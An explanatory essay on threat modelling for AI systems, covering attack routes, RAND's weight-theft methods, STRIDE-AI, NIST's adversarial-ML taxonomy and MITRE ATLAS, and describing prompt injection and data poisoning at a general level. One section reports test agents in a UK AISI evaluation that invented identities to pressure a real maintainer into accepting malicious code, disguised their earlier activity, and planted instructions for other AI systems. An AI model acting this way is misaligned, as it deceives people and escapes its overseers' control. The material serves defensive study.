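# Threat modelling for AI systems: types of threat, motives, and the purpose a project starts with

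## Threats, vulnerabilities and project charters: the basic terms

Threat modelling means working out in advance what harm could come to a system, who or what might cause it, and how. It began in computer security. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, credits Microsoft employees with much of the important work between about 1999 and 2012. AI developers have since adopted the practice, partly to decide which dangers to test a model for before they release it. *What is threat modeling?*, a section of the Threat Modeling Manifesto by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing "representations of a system" to highlight concerns about security and privacy. A representation can be a formal diagram of how data moves or a sketch on a whiteboard.

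A threat model starts from a description of the system, and whoever writes that description determines much of what the analysis can find. A team that draws its system as two servers and a database will mostly find threats to those components. A project's earliest description is often its founders' account of its purpose, which predates any diagram. How far that purpose shapes the project's later risks is a harder question, and answering it requires some basic terms.

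### Assets, vulnerabilities, threats and risk

The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects security definitions from NIST's own publications and a few others. NIST warns readers not to treat these definitions as official, apart from some wording taken from US law. The definitions vary, and the *Glossary* has more than twenty for "threat".

The prescription records on a village pharmacy's computer are an asset. The broadest definition in NIST's entry for *asset* is anything that has value to a person or organisation, so the drugs, the staff and the pharmacy's reputation are assets too. Some of the NIST definitions tie an asset's value to the organisation's own mission, while others tie it to "stakeholders". A pharmacy that values the records only for its own mission will guard them against loss, because it can't dispense without them. It has less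 reason to worry about someone secretly copying them, which would hurt patients without disrupting the business.

In the usual wording of NIST's entry for *vulnerability*, the term means a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A back door with a lock that doesn't catch is one example. "Trigger" covers accidents, so an old water pipe above a computer is also a vulnerability, even though nobody would exploit it.

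NIST's entry for *threat* mostly describes it as a circumstance or event that could do harm, such as a burglary or a burst pipe. Of these two, only the burglary has a threat actor, the burglar. One definition in NIST's entry for *threat actor* covers "an individual or a group posing a threat", and another covers any source of risk that can result in harm. AI researchers need the wider definition because an AI system can itself carry out a harmful act.

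NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For the pharmacy, these points include the doors and windows, the internet connection and the telephone, since a stranger can call and ask an assistant to read out a prescription. A sound front door with a good lock is still part of the attack surface, which people often confuse with vulnerability.

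Risk is typically a function of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, according to NIST's entry for the term. The simplest such function multiplies the two. Suppose a burglary has a 2% chance of happening in a given year and would cost £50,000, while a burst pipe has a 10% chance and would cost £4,000. The expected loss is £1,000 a year from burglary and £400 a year from the pipe. A lock that halves the chance of burglary is worth £500 a year, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the pipe.

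Multiplying likelihood by the size of the loss loses information, since a frequent small loss and a rare ruinous one can produce the same figure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, draw on an older scheme that separately describes a scenario of what can happen, its likelihood and its consequences. They complain that published risk estimates for AI largely stop at measuring what a model can do. A high score on a test of hacking skill, for example, is an input to a risk estimate, but it doesn't show who would be harmed, how likely the harm is or how large the loss would be.

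### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, reduced threat modelling to four questions, and much current practice follows them. A team starts with "What are we working on?" and moves on to "What can go wrong?" Once it has a list of problems, it asks "What are we going to do about it?" and, at the end, "Did we do a good job?" Shostack worked on the wording between 2006 and 2014 and advises people not to rephrase it.

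Shostack asks "What are we working on?" rather than "What are we building?" because "building" suggests that a team must analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change. "Working on" directs attention to the part that is still open to change. The word "we" also matters because the people who make a mobile app are responsible for the app, while its servers are the responsibility of those who run them. Shostack admits that a team that looks only at its own part can miss threats that appear only when the parts are combined. He accepts this risk, arguing that the wider the analysis, the smaller the share of it anyone can act on.

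He also intends the question to draw out goals, and his examples range from landing a man on the Moon to making an interface feel quicker. But teams commonly answer it with a data flow diagram, which can accurately show where information goes without showing why anybody wanted it.

People can ask "What can go wrong?" without first agreeing on what counts as a threat. That helps because Shostack's own definition, the promise of future violence, is much narrower than NIST's and would exclude a burst pipe. Teams can answer the question from imagination or with a checklist such as STRIDE, which sorts attacks by type.

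Shostack lists four responses to the third question. The pharmacist can mitigate the risk with a better lock, eliminate it by no longer keeping records on the premises, transfer it by buying insurance, or accept it. Insurance transfers only the pharmacy's financial loss, so the patients still bear theirs. Elimination is often the cheapest response if a team thinks of it early. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents which the company never uses again, where the sensible response is to stop collecting them.

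The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found any threats and fixed them. Shostack later widened it to cover whether the work was effective and efficient, and whether the people who did it would do it again. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, which he co-wrote, uses "a good enough job" instead. That wording suits beginners, though he thinks it draws attention away from the long term.

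All of this assumes that the people asking can change the system. In a separate paper, Shostack compares them with outsiders, who may be scientists doing research, consumers choosing between products, or people examining a system that a government is introducing. Outsiders have different information and different choices. A patient can ask what might go wrong at the pharmacy but can't inspect the back door, and the only thing the patient can do about a problem may be to switch pharmacies.

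### Two meanings of "threat model"

In security, a threat model describes the attackers who might target a system. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the standard version, which covers who might try to subvert the system, what they can do, and what they want.

Researchers in AI safety use "threat model" in a different sense. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defines it as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. The *threat models* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines it more loosely as a story of how a particular risk plays out. In this sense, the AI system is the source of the harm or part of the route to it, and there may be no attacker. In one of Bales's examples, highly capable AI systems seek power and use it to disempower humanity.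 In his own model, which has no single villain, AI contributes to many separate harms, such as disinformation and concentrated wealth, which make one another worse until the total amounts to a catastrophe.

The two kinds of model also rest on different evidence. A security team can examine an existing system, or at least a design for one, while a safety researcher often has to predict what a system will be like before anyone has built it. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, therefore splits a threat model into a development model of how people come to build very powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI leads to existential catastrophe. Shah argues that both models must describe the same AI, and he concedes in his slides that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either. Bales handles this uncertainty about future systems by stating the assumptions his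 conclusions depend on, including that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow.

Touzet and colleagues propose calling the general activity "risk modelling" and keeping "threat modelling" for cases where somebody intends harm. AI companies don't follow this distinction. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the common threat models among major developers include their products helping to build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. The first two usually involve a malicious person, but automated AI research need not. Several of the company safety frameworks compared in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also list both misuse by people and loss of control over the AI. Unlawful surveillance, a risk that an ordinary office product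 can carry, is one of the prominent risks that existing frameworks emphasise less, according to the report.

### What an AI system adds

Suppose a company builds a model that transcribes and summarises telephone calls. It sells the product to clinics, insurers, banks and other businesses with busy phone lines, which keep the summaries in their customers' files. A later version can also book appointments and send emails.

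Many of the threats here are old, since call-recording software has always had servers to break into and staff who choose bad passwords. AI changes where the product's behaviour comes from. In ordinary software a developer writes the rules, whereas in a trained model an algorithm infers them from data (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025, *Threat Modeling for AI*). An attacker can therefore alter the product without touching its code. For example, somebody who slips doctored recordings into the training data could teach the model to mishear one company's name. Controlling the data usually gives an attacker influence over the model rather than full control, but that influence is hard to spot because nobody can read the inferred rules directly.

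The training also produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Rescorla puts the cost of initially training AI models at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief avoids spending. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count eight types of AI asset, including some that a company might not think to protect, such as its own test results. An attacker can use a report on where the model fails as a guide.

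Inputs can also act as instructions. In SQL injection, a long-standing attack on databases, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data separate. A language model, however, receives both instructions and data in natural language. An article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that the corresponding attack, prompt injection, exploits what the model is supposed to do and probably has no complete fix. Defenders can offer statistical assurance at best. If a model summarises telephone calls, for example, a caller might say that the summary should record that the bank has verified the caller's identity. The model might report this as something the caller said, or it might follow the instruction and record the identity as verified.

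How much that matters depends on what the model can access. A model becomes an AI agent when software around it, called the wrapper, gives it tools. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of the tools, and the model returns a structured message naming the one to use. The wrapper then runs that tool and passes back the result, and it may not tell the user. This repeats until the task is done. In Rescorla's example, an agent summarises a malicious email, which causes it to send the user's other emails to an outsider. The first version of the call product could at worst write a false summary, but in the later version the same spoken sentence might send a customer's file to a stranger.

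An AI system can fail without an attacker. Rescorla points out that many models give different outputs for the same input and can misbehave in use after behaving properly in testing. The call model might leave a patient's allergy out of one summary in a thousand, for no reason that anyone can find.

### What a project charter contains

A project charter is a document, issued by the project's initiator or sponsor, that formally authorises the project and lets its manager use the organisation's resources. *The charter*, from the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body, takes this definition from the institute's 2004 guide. *Chapter 3. Project Initiation*, in a university textbook, lists what a charter contains, including the project's purpose, measurable objectives, main deliverables, assumptions, overall risks, schedule of milestones, money already approved, stakeholders, sponsor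 and conditions for ending the project.

The founding purpose is what the people who start a project want it to achieve, and the charter may not record it fully. One reason is that the charter presents the project leader's understanding of the objectives, according to *Chapter 3. Project Initiation*, and the leader may not be the person who first wanted the project. Another is that charters favour measurable goals. A manager in PMI's *And away we go* calls the business case the most important input to the charter because it shows which financial targets the project must hit to count as a success. The same article describes a 25-storey office building in Brazil whose project manager went to the board before writing the charter. He came away with a cost per square metre and an estimated construction time, and worked out the broader objectives, scope and risks from those figures.

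Founders can also leave part of their purpose out of the charter. Suppose the charter for the call product says its purpose is to save staff time, with a target of cutting note-taking from six minutes a call to one. The founders may want exactly that, or they may want a searchable archive of what customers say, which they hope to sell, and see note-taking as the feature that persuades clinics to sign up. They could approve the same charter in either case. But founders who want only the notes can delete each recording once the summary is done, while those who want the archive have to keep everything.

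The charter's entry for risks may not show this. Project managers often use "risk" to mean the effect of uncertainty on objectives, another sense that NIST also records. Touzet and colleagues set aside the international standard built on that sense because it deals with risk to an organisation, and they are concerned with harm to society at large. In the project manager's sense, late delivery of the call product is a risk, but a leaked diagnosis is one only if it would set the project back or if the objectives include the callers' privacy.

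## Informational, physical and social routes of attack

A diagnosis could leak from the call product in several ways. A hacker could break into the company's server, a burglar could steal a backup drive from a clinic, or a stranger could phone the reception desk, pose as the patient's daughter and ask to hear the summary. The patient suffers the same harm each time, but the company needs a different defence against each attack, since encrypting the files won't stop a receptionist from reading one aloud to the caller.

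A route is the way a threat reaches its target. The hacker takes an informational route, through data and software. The burglar takes a physical route, which can run through hardware, buildings or people's bodies. The stranger on the phone takes a social route, through people and their trust. The route doesn't determine what is harmed. The burglar and the hacker are both after data, and a hacker can kill people remotely by shutting down a hospital's ventilators.

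### Forms that each route takes against AI

An attacker on the informational route can poison a model's training data (for example, with doctored recordings), plant instructions in its inputs (for example, by speaking them during a call) or copy its weights. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, can run the model cheaply and escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions. RAND, an American research organisation, puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

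An attacker may not need the model file to copy a model. In model extraction and distillation, the attacker asks the model many questions through its ordinary interface, then uses the answers to reconstruct the model or train an imitation.

Physical attacks on hardware can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. An attacker can also change what a device's sensors pick up without touching the device. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In 84.8% of video frames from a moving car, the image classifier they were attacking mistook it for the sign they had chosen as the target. The most destructive physical attacks are on data centres, where AI models are trained and run.

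The most familiar social attack is phishing, in which an attacker uses a message to trick someone into giving up a password. Other social attacks involve no deception, such as bribing or blackmailing an engineer to copy the weights. Attackers also target the maintainers of open-source programs, often volunteers, who decide which changes to accept. AI developers depend heavily on open-source code, so a single maintainer's approval could put an attacker's code on many companies' machines.

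### Earlier three-way divisions

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) also divides threats into three, but its categories are digital, physical and political security. These mostly describe what an attack endangers rather than the route it takes. Someone who hacks a self-driving car to make it crash threatens physical security but takes an informational route. The paper puts automated phishing under digital security, but phishing takes the social route because it works by fooling a person. Political security, which includes propaganda and mass surveillance, doesn't match any single route. Propaganda works on people's trust, but a government can spy on its citizens by reading their emails or by putting cameras in the street.

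An older division is closer to the three routes. In *Semantic Attacks* (2000), the security writer Bruce Schneier described three waves of attacks on computer networks: physical attacks on machines and wires, syntactic attacks on the logic of software, and semantic attacks on the meaning people give to content. His example of a semantic attack was a forged press release about the company Emulex, whose share price fell 61% before the hoax was discovered.

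The social route is wider than Schneier's semantic category because it includes bribery, which doesn't mislead the person bribed. His division also assumes that only people interpret meaning. When a language model follows an instruction hidden in an email, no person has misunderstood anything, and the software may have no ordinary bug. Such an attack counts as informational here because the instruction reaches the system as data.

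American military doctrine uses nearly the same words for parts of the "information environment" rather than routes of attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2012 publication on information operations divided this environment into physical, informational and cognitive dimensions. The physical dimension includes people and equipment, the informational dimension concerns how information is stored and moved, and the cognitive dimension is what goes on in people's minds. One event normally involves all three. A radio broadcast, for instance, needs a transmitter, carries content and may change a listener's mind. Someone sorting attacks by route would ask only how the attacker got through, and could ignore the transmitter if nobody had tampered with it.

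### RAND's list of attack methods

RAND's list of ways to steal model weights is a harder test of the three routes because RAND did not design it around them. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

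A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the work to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that help a developer build better models. It kept the nine categories and listed 44 methods. The route column in this table is an interpretation, since RAND doesn't sort its methods by route.

| RAND's category | Methods in 2024 | Methods in 2026 | Main route |
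|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Informational |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | Informational, apart from social engineering |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | Informational |
| Bypassing the main security or access system | 3 | 2 | Informational |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Informational |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Physical |
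| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Social |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Mixed |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Mixed |

Two of RAND's categories fit more than one route. "Nontrivial access" includes side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out what a computer is doing from physical traces such as its radio emissions. A supply chain attack can come through a supplier's software, equipment or staff. The overlap is partly due to how RAND sorts methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say is by target, technique or the access required, whichever is most useful in practice.

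Six of the 44 methods are specific to insights: surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, exploiting former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away. The team also reworked the older entries, so the increase from 38 to 44 isn't simply these six. For example, the 2026 list includes seduction, which the 2024 list did not, and no longer includes model distillation.

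The balance of the list has also shifted, with the five mainly informational categories falling from 20 methods to 15 while "nontrivial access" tripled. The number of methods is a poor measure of danger, since merging two entries lowers it without making anyone safer. But the added surveillance makes sense, because stealing a model's weights means moving a file that can fill terabytes, whereas a visitor might pick up a valuable insight from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

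The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion and similar methods, as the highest-priority threat. They also rated several methods, including social engineering and the use of exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs. The high ranking for human intelligence reflects the judgement of only twenty workshop participants, and expert opinion on this threat varied widely in the 2024 study, as it did on physical access and supply chains. Opinions on ordinary hacking varied little.

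Both lists are about theft, which limits their use as general threat models. In 2024 RAND left out training data poisoning, along with prompt injection that doesn't lead to code execution, because thieves are less likely to use them to steal weights. The physical category includes even armed break-ins and military takeovers. It omits the bombing of data centres, which accounted for the most damaging physical attacks of 2026, because a bomb destroys weights without giving anyone a copy.

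### Strikes on data centres

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AWS rents computing power to other organisations, including for generative AI. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases firefighting caused water damage. The guards, fences, cameras and alarms at AWS sites keep out intruders but can't stop a drone or a missile.

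AP initially described the disruption as local and limited, unlike earlier AWS software failures that had caused outages around the world. The permanent losses became clear in September, when AFP reported in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) that AWS could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. AWS had "exhausted every option" for recovering data in Bahrain that customers hadn't moved before the sites went down. In the UAE, most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or from copies of data they could still reach.

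The location of the copies mattered more than the strength of the buildings. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another. That distance protects against a fire or a local power cut, but a military campaign can easily cover it. MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, had prepared for war by reserving computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that only about one customer in twenty was affected when a Russian attack destroyed the company's Kyiv data centre on 23 September.

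Backup copies can preserve a model's data and weights after a physical attack, but not the hardware needed to use them. In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a large Russian technology company. Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* (2026) reports that the affected sites housed supercomputers with American-designed Nvidia processors. Yandex could keep a copy of a model in another city, but it would still need processors to run it, and Russia has had trouble buying advanced chips since 2022. The long-term effect of the strikes on Russian AI is uncertain.

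Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law generally forbids data centre operators to jam a drone or shoot it down without official permission. They can instead put screens around generators and ventilation units, hang netting to block aerial reconnaissance, and install sensors that warn of an approaching drone.

Whether an enemy may lawfully attack a data centre also depends on how it is currently used, whatever the company's founders intended. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, told Politico, whose article appears in Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, that the data centre must make an effective contribution to military operations and its destruction must offer a concrete military advantage. Storing military secrets or running military AI tools could provide grounds for an attack. If a cloud company takes on an army as a customer,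 a clinic with files in the same building may therefore face a risk unrelated to its own work.

Physical attacks can also target people. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) describes two American cases from April 2026, drawing on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Someone fired 13 shots at the door of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Four days later an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting the gate on fire. The man charged over the second attack has pleaded not guilty. Nobody died in either, and the think tank found no sign of a coordinated campaign.

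### Test agents that pressured a maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026 that AI agents had been trying to deceive real people during one of its evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff were comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent practises hacking, for example by finding a protected piece of data. They ran seven models a total of 122 times. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do.

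In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project to solve its task. It researched the people who ran the project, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. After a public challenge, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

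The same evaluation produced an example of the informational route. An agent tried to plant malicious instructions where it reasoned that other automated AI systems might read and follow them. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the agents' actions.

Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone, so the episode is good evidence that a model can turn to the social route by itself. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort and are not independent cases. AISI had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. These errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even with the instructions it needed. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions had effects in the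 real world, and how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

### Attacks that combine routes

The attempt on the open-source project involved two routes. Pressuring the maintainer was social. If it had worked, the malicious code would have reached other people's computers through software, which is informational. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that real campaigns typically chain several methods, so such mixtures should be common.

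Labelling each step makes more sense than giving the whole attack one label. A security team that files the case under "informational" may buy a better code scanner and forget about the maintainer, whose suspicion stopped the attack, while a team that files it under "social" may train maintainers and neglect to limit what a bad update can do. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

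Some steps are still hard to label. One of the AISI agents sent messages and files meant to get people or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Such a step is social if a person reads the message and runs the code, and informational if a coding tool does so without human approval. The defences differ because a person can learn to be suspicious of strangers, while the owner of a coding tool can stop it from running unfamiliar code.

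The stickers on the stop sign also involve two steps. Somebody physically alters the sign, and the camera then turns it into data that the classifier misreads. A road crew can clean the sign, and the car's maker can check the classifier's output against a map. The shooting in Indianapolis began as a physical attack, but the note could also frighten other councillors into voting against data centres. That effect would be social, and stronger doors wouldn't prevent it.

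### The routes for the call product

Labelled step by step, the main threats to the call product look like this:

| What could happen | Route |
|---|---|
| Someone slips doctored recordings into the training data | Informational |
| A caller speaks an instruction and the model follows it | Informational |
| A caller talks a receptionist into reading out a summary | Social |
| An engineer takes a bribe and copies the weights | Social, then informational |
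| A burglar steals a backup drive | Physical |
| A drone destroys the data centre that holds the only copy of the files | Physical |
| False identities win a maintainer's approval for malicious code, which the company then installs | Social, then informational |
| The model leaves an allergy out of a summary | Informational, with no attacker |

A caller who falsely claims that the bank has verified their identity is using a social route if a clerk believes the claim, and an informational route if an AI model records it as fact. Replacing the clerk with the model therefore changes the route but doesn't remove the threat, and the bank's staff training no longer helps.

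The founders' plans for the recordings make little difference to the routes of attack. A hacker can break in, or a burglar can take a drive, whether the founders delete each recording or keep an archive to sell. The plans do affect how much the intruder gets, which could be one day's calls or several years' worth.

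## Classifying attacks by technique and by what they damage

Security analysts also sort attacks by the technique the attacker uses and by the damage they do, because attacks that take the same route can do different kinds of damage. For example, a burglar who steals a clinic's backup drive and a burglar who smashes it both take a physical route. The clinic can recover from the smashed drive if it has another copy, but another copy doesn't help the patients whose records were stolen.

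### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of six threats, named after their initials. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, credit Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg with defining it, and call it the most mature of the popular methods. Each threat violates one property that a secure system should have. The examples here apply the checklist to the call product:

| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
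|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Authenticity | A stranger logs in with a receptionist's password |
| Tampering (changing data) | Integrity | Someone slips doctored recordings into the training data |
| Repudiation (removing evidence of an action in order to deny it) | Non-repudiability | A clerk reads a neighbour's summary, then deletes the log entry |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A hacker copies the stored summaries |
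| Denial of service (using up resources) | Availability | Someone floods the service with fake calls, so real ones go unsummarised |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have) | Authorisation | A caller's spoken instruction makes the agent email out another customer's file |

One attack can fall under several rows, since the stranger with the password will probably read the summaries too. The checklist mainly helps a team consider threats it would otherwise forget. Fewer people think about repudiation, for example, than about hackers copying files. If the founders delete every recording and a bank's customer later denies having asked for a transfer, the bank has only the model's summary as evidence.

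The table has no column for the attacker. The hacker who copies the summaries could be a blackmailer looking for a few embarrassing diagnoses, a fraudster who wants as many account details as possible, or a teenager showing off to friends. All of them breach confidentiality, but they would target different customers and give up at different points. A team can't estimate how likely the attack is without some idea of who might try it and why. Mauri and Damiani describe information disclosure as information "stolen and sold for profit", which adds a motive the category doesn't need, since someone who posts the diagnoses online for free also breaches confidentiality.

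The company itself could also cause the harm. Suppose the founders sell their archive to an advertiser under a contract term that the clinics accepted without reading. Nobody has impersonated anyone, altered a file or exceeded their permissions, but the advertiser now has the patients' diagnoses. An analyst could still call this a breach of confidentiality by deciding that the patients' permission counts, rather than the clinics'. STRIDE leaves that decision to the team, and a team that works for the founders may well decide in their favour.

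### STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani adapted the checklist to machine learning under the name STRIDE-AI. They first had to redefine the six properties, because a trained model can fail in ways that an ordinary program doesn't. A server is available if it responds, but they consider a model available only if it computes "useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise", so a call model that promptly returns gibberish counts as unavailable. They tie this definition to the model's intended purpose. For example, a summary that records a complaint but omits the caller's name might be useful to a company that counts complaints but useless to a clinic.

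Their definition of confidentiality for training data compares two models. The first, *F*, is trained on the training set *f*. The second, *F′*, is trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, which replaces one entry *e*, such as a recording of one patient's call, with a random entry *r*. The training set is confidential if someone who observes *F* can infer the same information about *e* as someone who observes *F′*, which was trained without it.

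Some models contain their training data by design. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new item *x* the label of the most similar training item, *pₓ*, so *F*(*x*) = *f*(*pₓ*). It needs the training set to do this, so anyone who gives the model to an outside service also gives it the data.

Mauri and Damiani identify what can go wrong using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method that spread from the military to aerospace, nuclear electronics and car-making. The people responsible for each asset list what it should do and what it must not do. The team then works out which functions depend on others and looks for defects, called failure modes, that would impair them. Finally, security analysts match each failure mode to one or more STRIDE threats. A failure mode can come from bad design as well as from an attacker, so the team can find weaknesses before anyone has thought of an attack.

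Mauri and Damiani sort machine-learning assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts (such as hardware designs), and analyse the data, models and artefacts in detail. The first data asset on their list is the system's requirements, including its business goals. Requirements can be unclear, or can understate how serious an information leak would be. They know of no direct attack on a system's requirements, but they cite cases, some in medical diagnosis, where defective requirements led to unexpected legal liability.

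STRIDE-AI thus treats something close to a project charter as an asset that can fail, though the match to STRIDE is awkward. Mauri and Damiani classify requirements under denial of service alone, which makes sense if bad requirements produce a useless model. But if the requirements understate the danger of leaks, the likely harm is disclosure.

The worked example is a European solar power company that uses a model to predict equipment failures. Sensors at each plant send readings to a data logger, which signs them. The company's own platform adds labels and passes the data to an outside platform, which trains the model. An attacker could insert invented readings into the training data or change the labels on real ones. The signatures stop invented readings but don't protect the labels, which the company adds after the logger has signed the data. A team that had noted only that its training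 data was signed would have missed the risk to the labels.

Mauri and Damiani then score three threats with DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 10 and averages the results. Tampering with the training data gets 7, 2, 6, 2 and 5, for an average of 4.4. Spoofing averages 4.0, and interfering with the running model averages 5.2. They acknowledge that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective, and they use it only for a quick first assessment. The highest and lowest averages differ by 1.2 points, so another rater could easily rank the threats differently.

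In one example, interference ranked highest even though the attacker only slows the model down by moving it from a fast processor to an ordinary one. The delay matters because the company wants to act before equipment fails and cuts the power. The same delay would hardly matter for a model that drafted annual reports. Mauri and Damiani therefore call it essential to consider a system's purpose when evaluating the risk of each failure.

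### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, known as AI 100-2. It separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces text or images. Within each kind, it classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life when they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge of the system.

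For predictive AI, the stage is either training or deployment. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker corrupts the data or the model. During deployment, an attacker can try evasion, altering an input so that the model misreads it, as with the stickers on the stop sign. An attacker can also query the model to extract private information, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

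Vassilev and colleagues list six kinds of capability. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs it receives in use, or the source code, or may only be able to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, under which attackers can add training examples but can't choose their labels. If the call company's own staff write the transcripts for training, for example, someone who sends in doctored recordings has to attack through the sound alone.

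Attacks range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing about it and uses the same interface as everyone else. Black-box attacks are the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a defence holds up in the worst case.

The goals for predictive AI are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, and the list for generative AI adds misuse. Vassilev and colleagues define goals "in terms of the system properties they seek to violate", so a goal is an effect on the system rather than the attacker's reason for causing it. Teaching the call model to mishear a company's name is an integrity violation whether a rival or a former employee of the company does it. One motive can also lead to any of the goals. An extortionist could demand the same ransom by threatening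 to shut down the call service, corrupt its summaries or publish them.

The taxonomy defines an integrity violation as forcing a model to make predictions that fit the attacker's objective, but it doesn't classify those objectives. This is reasonable in a document about technical attacks, because a defender can check training data for tampering without knowing who might have done it. But a defender deciding how much to spend on those checks needs the categories of motive that other researchers have developed.

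Knowing the technique isn't enough to identify the attacker's goal either. The index of attacks on generative AI lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. On the taxonomy's status page, NIST reports an error on one of the index's two pages and plans to correct it in a later revision. The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which describes how an attacker gets in rather than what the attack damages.

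Different taxonomies can classify the same attack differently. Mauri and Damiani treat slowing down the solar company's model as tampering because the attacker interferes with how the model runs. Vassilev and colleagues put this technique, generally called an energy-latency attack, under availability because users can't get timely results. Both labels are defensible, but a company's count of tampering incidents would depend on which taxonomy it used.

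Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional cyberattacks to older taxonomies and exclude failures with no attacker. For the call product, their taxonomy would cover the doctored recordings and the spoken instruction, but not the stolen drive or the allergy that the model omits by itself.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS arranges attacks by tactic, meaning the role a step plays in the attack. The tactics run from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to exfiltration (removing data) and impact. Under each tactic, ATLAS lists techniques, the methods attackers use to carry out that step.

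ATLAS includes observed attacks, demonstrations by security teams and findings from academic research. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for its use (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). The label "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter on the ATLAS website that separates emerging threats from mature ones. A small company with little money for security could use it to deal with proven techniques first.

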